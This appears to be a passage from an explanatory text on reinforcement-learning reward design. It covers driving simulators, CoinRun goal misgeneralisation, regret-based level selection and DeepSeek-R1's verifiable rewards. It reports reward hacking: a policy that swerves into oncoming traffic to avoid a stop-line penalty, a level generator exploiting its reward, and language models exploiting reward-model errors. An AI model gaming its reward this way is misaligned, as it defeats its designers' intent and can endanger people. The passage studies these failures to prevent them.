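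One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 2 points for entering the other lane, but only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points. A parked car earns 0. Arriving safely earns 1,003 points, so that is still the best policy, but a car that can't drive safely earns more by setting off than by staying parked.

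Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards that passed the first check was for crossing a junction. The car earned −1 point for staying parked, 0.8 for arriving and −10.1 for crashing. Driving therefore earned more than staying parked if the car's chance of crossing safely was above p = 0.835, or about five crossings for every crash. The strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving if the car crashed less than once per kilometre. The researchers roughly estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about once every 2,000 kilometres.

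These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But the gap is so large that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the conclusion.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If a car earns 1 point per metre, enforcing a standard of one crash per 2,000 kilometres would take a penalty of about 2 million points. With that penalty, an untrained car that crashes every hundred metres would quickly learn to stay parked, much as POET's walkers froze in front of wide gaps. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

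They also found that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping rewards for particular ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the papers the researchers studied most closely, and none of those eight discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. Eight teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

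Even a simple measure of progress can be a poor reward. If the reward is the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi.

### Gigaflow's simulated traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy that researchers at Apple trained to control cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians without any data from human drivers. They trained it in a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors.

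Each agent starts at a random point on one of eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, shears and mirrors to make 128 variants. The agent has to reach a random destination, sometimes through waypoints. It observes the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users but not where they are going. The simulator also makes up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

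The reward is the sum of nine terms. Most have a weight w that the simulator draws at random for each agent at the start of an episode.

| Term | Points | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −w for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
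| Lane | Small amounts for following the lane's centre and direction | Several weights |
| Speed | Up to 0.0025 per second for moving forward along the lane | Fixed |
| Reversing | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | −w for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | Fixed |

The agents learned to take turns at a merge, make three-point turns and drive round the block when a road was closed, although no reward term was specific to merging or turning round. Some of these skills appeared very late, as in hide-and-seek. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. Cars in the farthest lane still sometimes failed to merge after 10 billion steps of experience, but every car got through after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres.

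### Weights that the policy can see

Each agent observes its own reward weights along with the road, so one network can learn many driving styles. This technique is called reward conditioning. An agent with a high collision weight learns to keep its distance, while one with a low red-light weight learns that it can sometimes run red lights.

The policy needs the reward weights as an input. The reward is a weighted sum, so a policy without that input would maximise its average return over all the weights, which is nearly the same as training with the average weights. It would learn one compromise driving style, however widely the weights varied.

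Suppose an agent at a red light can expect 1 more point from the rest of its trip. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of that point to about 0.967. Ignoring the risk of a crash, running the light therefore increases the return only if the penalty w is below 0.033. If the light stayed red for a minute, that threshold would rise to 0.18. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training. The trained policy still waited at longer lights in the tests, because it reacts to the current situation and keeps no record of how long it has waited.

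Agents can't see one another's reward weights, so each has to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing which is which. This makes the training environment more varied than the maps alone would. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests self-play without this variety. The researchers trained driving policies for up to 100 billion steps, some with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, and others with added terms for comfort and lane position. They then tested the policies among copies of themselves and among rule-based cars. More training did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic, and the researchers recommend reward conditioning as a remedy.

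A user can change the driving style without retraining by changing the reward weights, but someone still has to choose those weights. For a long safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights to their maximum values. Reward conditioning moves some of the tuning from before training to after it, when trying a new setting takes very little compute.

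### Results on unfamiliar roads

The same policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan, which uses recorded situations from four cities, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier method. On Waymax, another simulator based on real recordings, it scored 99.2, compared with at most 94.3 for earlier methods. The team devised this overall score because Waymax doesn't have one. The policy also came first on three sets of CARLA routes, but these results are weaker evidence of how it handles new conditions, because it trained on variants of CARLA's own maps.

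The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers watched all 187 collisions and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's vehicle or the scenario began with a collision already in progress.

In the long test, 50 copies of the policy drove together with cautious weights. They averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the comparison favours the policy, because every other driver was an equally cautious copy of it and the simulator added less noise than in training.

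The driving also looked fairly human. On a test of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, the policy scored 0.62 and the best method trained on human data scored 0.66. However, the scale is narrow, since vehicles that never moved scored 0.50.

All these results come from one trained policy, so they don't show how much the driving would change if the policy were trained with another random seed. They also come entirely from simulation, where the policy received a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) later extended self-play to policies that drive from images and tested them on real-world recordings.

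Gigaflow also treats pedestrians as very small vehicles. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share the same equations of motion and way of choosing goals. The newer system uses separate rewards, goals and dynamics for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which may be more realistic but also requires the designers to specify more.

### Whether nine terms are minimal

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic" and say they did not design delicate reward terms. A year later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, described the same reward as "nine individually tuned reward terms". Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers.

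The reward is generic in the sense that it stays the same on every map and for every kind of road user. Its weights vary widely, by a factor of up to 100 for lane direction, so the results can't depend on one precise setting. The agents also learned far more skills than the reward has terms.

But several terms do specify how to drive. The reward for keeping to the centre of the lane is one of the shaping rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised, and the penalty for reversing discourages a manoeuvre that is sometimes useful. The designers also adjusted details of the reward after seeing their effects. They found that the speed term made early training faster and helped to prevent gridlock. They switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, which made agents more willing to wait. The reward is therefore partly prescriptive, though much less so than one with a separate term for every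 manoeuvre.

It is also surprisingly lenient about crashes. Suppose a trip has one waypoint, and a car with the highest collision weight crashes at 10 metres per second after passing it. The car earns 1 point for the waypoint and loses 3 + 1 = 4 for the crash, a total of −3. A safe trip earns 2 points and staying parked earns about 0, ignoring the small terms. Knox and colleagues' formula then gives p = 0.6, so driving breaks even with staying parked at three safe trips for every two crashes.

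The policy nevertheless crashed very rarely. Crashing brings no benefit, so once an agent knows how to avoid it, even a modest penalty is enough to make it do so. Knox and colleagues' check matters more for a car that can't yet drive safely and has to decide whether to set off. An enormous amount of simulated practice made that situation rare, at least in simulation.

### A second attempt in Tartu

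A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to use a policy trained by self-play to drive a real car in the city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks, a transformer and a simpler type called Deep Sets, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They modelled the reward on Gigaflow's, with randomised weights.

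| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 96.4 | 93.6 |

Differences in network size, amount of training and maps could each account for much of the gap, so the lower scores don't show that the reward works badly. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets network on 630 years, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. The Tartu networks also trained on a different map, while Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's roads.

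The transformer had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA as Gigaflow, but it ran many red lights. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these violations and found that about 84% occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define the offence differently. CARLA counts a violation if the light changes before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the stop line.

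The other 16% came from reward hacking. The training simulator penalised a car for touching a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to swerve around it through the oncoming lane and run the red light without that penalty. The lane term slightly penalises driving against traffic, but the penalty for a brief swerve can be smaller than the one for touching the line. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, and they don't know why its policy ran very few red lights.

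They were also unsure how Gigaflow treated stop signs. The paper's main text mentions a penalty for running them, but its detailed list of reward terms mentions only red lights. Such gaps are common. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

Reward conditioning produced different driving styles. About 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with about 19% expected if collisions were unrelated to the weights. One careless driver was enough to make a crash more likely, and the other driver's caution made little difference.

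The policy learned to follow some traffic rules without a reward term for them. In 127 of 128 scenes that began with a car in the wrong lane for its turn, the policy moved it to the correct lane. It was less reliable around pedestrians, stopping in 39% of scenes where one was waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of scenes it drove across in front.

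The team also built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide unless one of them slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though a line on the side road marked where the other car should yield. Hiding these lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so the cars had learned to avoid each other without learning the right-of-way rule.

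### Why a simple reward leaves conventions open

A rule about who goes first is a convention, which works as long as everyone follows the same version. Suppose arriving is worth 1 point, a short wait reduces that to 0.99, and a crash loses 1 point. Each cell gives the main-road car's return, then the side-road car's.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.99 |
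| Main-road car waits | 0.99, 1 | 0.98, 0.98 |

The two good outcomes each give a total of 1.99 points, so the reward doesn't favor either rule. Copies of the same policy can settle on either and never crash. But if they settle on "side road first", they will pull out in front of people who expect the main road to have priority. When they are on the main road, they will brake for people who are already waiting for them to pass.

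Two driving policies trained by self-play can each drive perfectly among their own copies but crash when they meet. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An optimal strategy in such a game guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which optimal strategy training finds.

As with gaits that earn equal returns, neither varied maps nor longer training settles the question, because both rules work at every junction.

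A designer can write some conventions into the reward. The map records the direction of every lane, so a program can easily penalise a car for driving on the wrong side. Failure to yield is harder to detect. A car that pulls out ten seconds ahead of another has done nothing wrong, while one that forces the other to brake hard has failed to yield, and there are many cases in between. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded. Drivers also have conventions about following distances, merging and narrow streets, and each might need its own reward term.

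Gigaflow's random weights partly solve this problem. They make other drivers unpredictable, so an agent has to watch what they do instead of relying on a fixed rule. In one test, the policy turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when it didn't. Training this way makes the policy safer around strangers, but it doesn't make the policy easy for people to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and uses a large model of human driving to reduce it.

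### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human data would be enough. They used a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They added a penalty for departing from human driving, much as walking robots can learn style from a reference motion.

First, they trained a network called the anchor to predict a human driver's actions from 30 minutes of recordings. They then trained a new policy by self-play with the simple reward. At each update, they added this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

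penalty = λ × average of Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the policy's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers all actions, and the average covers the situations the policy encounters. The penalty is zero when the policy and the anchor agree, and becomes large when the policy almost never takes an action that the anchor often takes.

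Suppose the anchor waits at a side road 90% of the time. A policy that also waits 90% of the time has no penalty. One that waits only 10% of the time has a penalty of 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76, multiplied by λ. If both policies earn the same reward, even a very small λ gives the human-like policy the higher total. This probably helps explain why a small amount of recorded human driving can be useful. The recordings are needed mainly for choices that the reward leaves open, while self-play provides most of the driving skill.

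The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes not used in training. In each scene, a policy controlled one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Result | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reaching the destination without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |

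At-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The anchor may be partly responsible for the extra road departures, since a network trained on 30 minutes of driving probably handles road edges imperfectly. Collisions that were not the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%, possibly because the recorded cars can't brake and so hit a slower car from behind more often.

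With the anchor, the policy drove more slowly, taking 64 time steps on average to complete a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so a policy with only the simple reward tends to rush, whereas people usually only want to arrive on time. The anchored policy also kept larger gaps and yielded more often at junctions. Its collisions were less severe, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

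With ten minutes of recordings, the at-fault collision rate fell only to 1.4%. It was 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with 30 hours, so more data helped little further on this measure. An imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%, although its movements were more like those of human drivers.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects to an earlier version of this approach on the grounds that a penalty for departing from recorded driving can prevent self-play from finding anything better. Cornelisse and colleagues' policies outperformed their own anchors, so the penalty did not limit them to copying. But the result probably depends on λ and the quality of the anchor, and the researchers say they don't yet understand how sensitive it is to the anchor.

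Besides the anchor, the recordings supplied real road layouts, starting positions and destinations for every training scene, even for the policy trained by self-play alone. The designers specified very little in the reward, but the data gave the agents realistic situations to practise in.

The choice of other drivers in training also affected collision rates. When the researchers trained policies against recorded traffic instead of by self-play, at-fault collisions in that traffic fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The same policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Recorded cars never react, so a policy can learn to fit around their movements without learning to negotiate with other drivers.

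For the same reason, a low collision rate among recorded cars is only indirect evidence that a policy can share the road with people. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate for the policies with an anchor rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions were nearly impossible to avoid because a recorded car cut sharply into the policy's lane. A human driver in the recorded car's place might have seen the policy's car and waited.

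## CoinRun and the limits of varied levels

Varied maps can't teach a self-play driver which right-of-way rule to follow if either rule works at every junction. An agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way. In the video game CoinRun, agents earned their reward by getting a coin. Because the coin was always at the end of the level, agents trained on 100,000 different levels learned to run to the end and ignore the coin.

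### Skill on new levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of which move. The level ends when the character collects the coin, touches an obstacle and dies, or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps. The reward is very simple and generic, since the agent earns a fixed number of points for the coin and nothing else.

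A program generates the levels. For each one, it draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The easier levels help an untrained agent learn the harder ones, much like the low hurdles on DeepMind's courses.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets containing different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels. The table shows averages over five seeds for one of the networks they used.

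| Levels in the training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones, so it had learned much that was specific to the training levels. With an unlimited supply, it saw about 2 million levels in training and did as well on new levels as on those. The network also mattered, since a simpler one solved only 90.0% of new levels even with unlimited training levels. Other games needed more variety. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved 87.5% of new ones, and it took 128,000 to reach 99.1%.

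This is good evidence that varied levels produce skills that carry over to new levels. But the new levels came from the same program as the training levels, so they also had the coin at the far right. An agent that had learned to reach the end of the level would have scored just as well as one that had learned to reach the coin.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two possibilities by moving the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin worth 10 points and always next to the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The behaviour was the same with several seeds.

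Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a character that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, and a script that switched at random between three ways of moving right, including jumping, collected it 55.50% of the time. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may exist only because the trained agent avoided obstacles better and therefore passed more coins. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's own training method, but these results are for the standard agent.

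Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agents' results with an estimate of how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. The agent learned to run and jump in the other levels, but had no reason there to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

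The original agents might have learned to run to the wall, where the coin had always been, or to run right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to run right.

PPO's estimates of the return were highest just before the wall. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, a visible coin made no detectable difference to these estimates. A designer who inspected them would have learned that the coin didn't matter, but would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

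Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's network does not represent the coin. They let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake, perhaps because it did not register a misplaced coin as unfamiliar.

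### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, despite receiving correct feedback in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by behaviour, so an agent can have a "goal" in this sense without representing one in its network.

An agent can fail in new conditions by losing its skills or by using them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it moved around skilfully, followed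 the partner and kept losing points. Although it could observe these losses, it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, which shows that misdirected skill can do more harm than a lack of skill.

Reward hacking also produces skilful but unwanted behaviour. The behaviour's score on the training reward distinguishes the two. The bicycle that rode in circles earned a high return, and the driving policy that swerved around a stop line avoided a penalty. In both cases, the reward was wrong. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, as its designers would want. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, because it is correct but consistent with more than one goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the coin experiment as its example.

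### Two goals with equal reward

The table compares an agent that goes for the coin with one that goes for the right-hand end of the level. The levels are invented, but the 10-point reward and 0.999 discount factor come from Langosco and colleagues.

| Level | Return of coin-seeking agent | Return of end-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training: flat ground, coin at the end, 100 steps away | 9.05 | 9.05 |
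| Training: pits, coin at the end, 200 steps away | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| Training: moving monsters, coin at the end, 400 steps away | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Test: coin on a high ledge, 150 steps away | 8.61 | 0 |

Another 100,000 levels like the first three would make both agents better at dealing with pits and monsters, but would not distinguish between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, a training method that guarantees good performance only in those situations may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

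If a share α of the training levels resemble the fourth, the coin-seeking agent's average advantage is 8.61α points per level. That is 0.17 points if α is 2% but less than 0.01 if α is 0.1%. At 0.1%, an agent could ignore the coin and still get very close to the best possible training score.

The share needed depends on the game, so two per cent is not a general rule. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse continued to rely on the location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide.

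The variation that matters may be unrelated to the layout. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Only apples earned points, but the agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that hit them. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so the agent learned to focus on shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, because it had experienced a world without monsters. Shah and colleagues think it is very difficult to anticipate every kind of variation that will matter, because many features of the world stay fixed during any training run.

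### Which goal an agent learns

If the training levels don't distinguish between two goals, a designer might still be able to predict which one the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that provide more frequent feedback. Running right is simpler than going for the coin because the agent doesn't have to recognise the coin.

Such predictions can be difficult even in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring colour to shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour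 channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different seed could change which object an agent preferred, so agents that look equally good in training can pursue different goals afterwards purely by chance.

Brown and Young (2026) found some regularities in how agents generalise goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. If both targets were red, for example, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned less about the second target's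 shape.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these choices from an agent's training history. After they fitted it to agents with one target, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. This suggests that goals learned from ambiguous training may be partly predictable. However, they used one algorithm, one type of network and one seed for each training history, so they could not directly measure the differences between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

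### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who doesn't know which levels would reveal a wrong goal can let a program search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that chooses levels by the agent's regret:

regret on a level = best possible return − the agent's return

In the coin example, the end-seeking agent has a regret of 0 on the three training levels and 8.61 on the test level. A program that searches for high regret would choose the test level repeatedly until the agent learned to go for the coin. Searching for the lowest return wouldn't work as well, because the program could choose a level with the coin walled off. Every agent earns 0 there, so an agent can't learn anything from it. The regret on that level is also 0, since the best possible return is 0.

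Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this method. Both assume that training finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best. The first concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. If levels that separate the goals make up a share α of the mixture, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α in average return. Training may therefore settle on that policy when α is no larger than ε.

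The second theorem concerns training that minimises the highest regret on any level. The policy can see which level it is in, so in principle it could play every level perfectly and have no regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level was in the original mixture. It therefore can't ignore the coin on any level where doing so would cause a regret of more than ε.

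The experiments used three grid-world games in which a mouse searches a maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner, and in the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, Keys and Chests, the mouse earns points for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The levels that distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys are useless.

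With random sampling, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the first and third games unless at least about 10% of the training levels separated the goals. In the game with the dish, about 1% was enough. Choosing levels by regret worked with smaller shares of these levels in every game. In the corner game, for example, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best combination, which edited existing levels and calculated each level's highest possible return exactly, worked well at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

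One important limit of the method is that the program must be able to reach levels that separate the goals. If no training level has the cheese away from the corner and the edits never move it, the program can't detect that the mouse is ignoring the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create such levels, the method prevented the failure even when the original set had none.

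Second, the reward must be correct on the unusual levels. CoinRun's reward depends on the coin, so it remains correct when the coin moves. If a designer had instead written "10 points for touching the end wall", the agent would get the same reward on the original levels, but moving the coin would not correct its goal.

The third limit is that the best possible return is usually unknown. A common estimate is the highest return the agent has earned on a level. Suppose a level has three chests, but the mouse has always spent so long collecting keys that it opened only one chest. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the program does not prioritize that level. With this kind of estimate, the level-editing method did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests.

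Researchers are still working on better estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes one that consistently improved performance across several methods of choosing levels, though the aim was to make agents more capable, not to give them correct goals. Automatic level selection can also go wrong because it has a reward of its own. PAIRED, an older system, trains a second agent and uses the gap between the two agents' returns as its estimate. Its level generator is rewarded for widening that gap, and Dharna and colleagues describe how it learned to exploit this reward. It appeared to identify which agent was which, then pushed one with stronger forces and made the task easier for the other.

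### Whether another reward term could have helped

An extra reward term would probably not have prevented the CoinRun failure as long as the coin stayed at the end of every training level. A bonus for approaching the coin would have worked almost exactly like a bonus for moving right. A penalty for running past the coin would never have applied, because the coin was against the end wall. More generally, if two agents behave identically on every training level, any reward based on their behaviour gives them the same return, though an added term might still change which goal is easier to learn.

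Hand-tuning the reward would have had the same difficulty. These agents ran straight to the coin on the training levels, so a designer would have seen no sign that a term was missing.

A larger reward could help once some levels have the coin elsewhere. If the coin were worth 100 points instead of 10 on those levels, the coin-seeking agent's average advantage would be ten times as large, just as if those levels were ten times as common. But the designer would first have to know that the coin's position mattered, and could then move the coin in more levels instead.

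## Language models rewarded for correct answers

Designers can train a language model to reason by rewarding each good step, or by rewarding only a correct final answer and letting the model learn the reasoning that leads to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek took the second approach in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to solve competition mathematics problems using rewards from two simple automatic checks.

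A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is an episode. The model is also the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Unlike DeepMind's walkers, which started untrained, the model has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of web pages and books, in a stage called pretraining.

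### Two automatic checks

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a reward based on correct answers. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the formula:

reward = accuracy + format

The model has to write the final answer to a maths problem in a set form, such as inside a box, so that an automatic checker can compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

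A reward from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. The main alternative is a learned reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning because they had seen language models get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to correct those errors would have taken more computation and complicated the training process.

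*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that a program takes little compute to run and gives the same answer the same score every time. It also states that a check is hard to game only when passing it amounts to achieving the goal.

The form of the question affects how well a check meets this condition. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand. A guess at a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it.

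The reward meets both of the usual criteria for being generic, since it doesn't specify a method of reasoning and its formula is the same for every problem. But each problem comes with its own answer or tests, so much of the specification is in the training data, and someone has to collect problems with reliable answers.

### Learning from sixteen attempts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question in training. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against the others:

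advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

As in PPO, a positive advantage makes an answer more probable. PPO normally uses a second large network to predict the return. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

The table shows the advantages when all 16 answers have the right format, so that only accuracy differs.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
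|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

If the model's 16 answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Before training, the model solved 15.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME. At that success rate, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the model solves a question only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 600. The problems therefore need to be near the model's current ability, like the opponents in hide-and-seek.

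The advantage applies to the whole answer. If a correct solution contains a useless detour, training makes both the detour and the step that solved the problem more likely. Training can separate the two only by averaging over many answers.

### Longer answers and more checking

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work, went back to earlier steps and tried other methods, although the reward had no term for length or checking.

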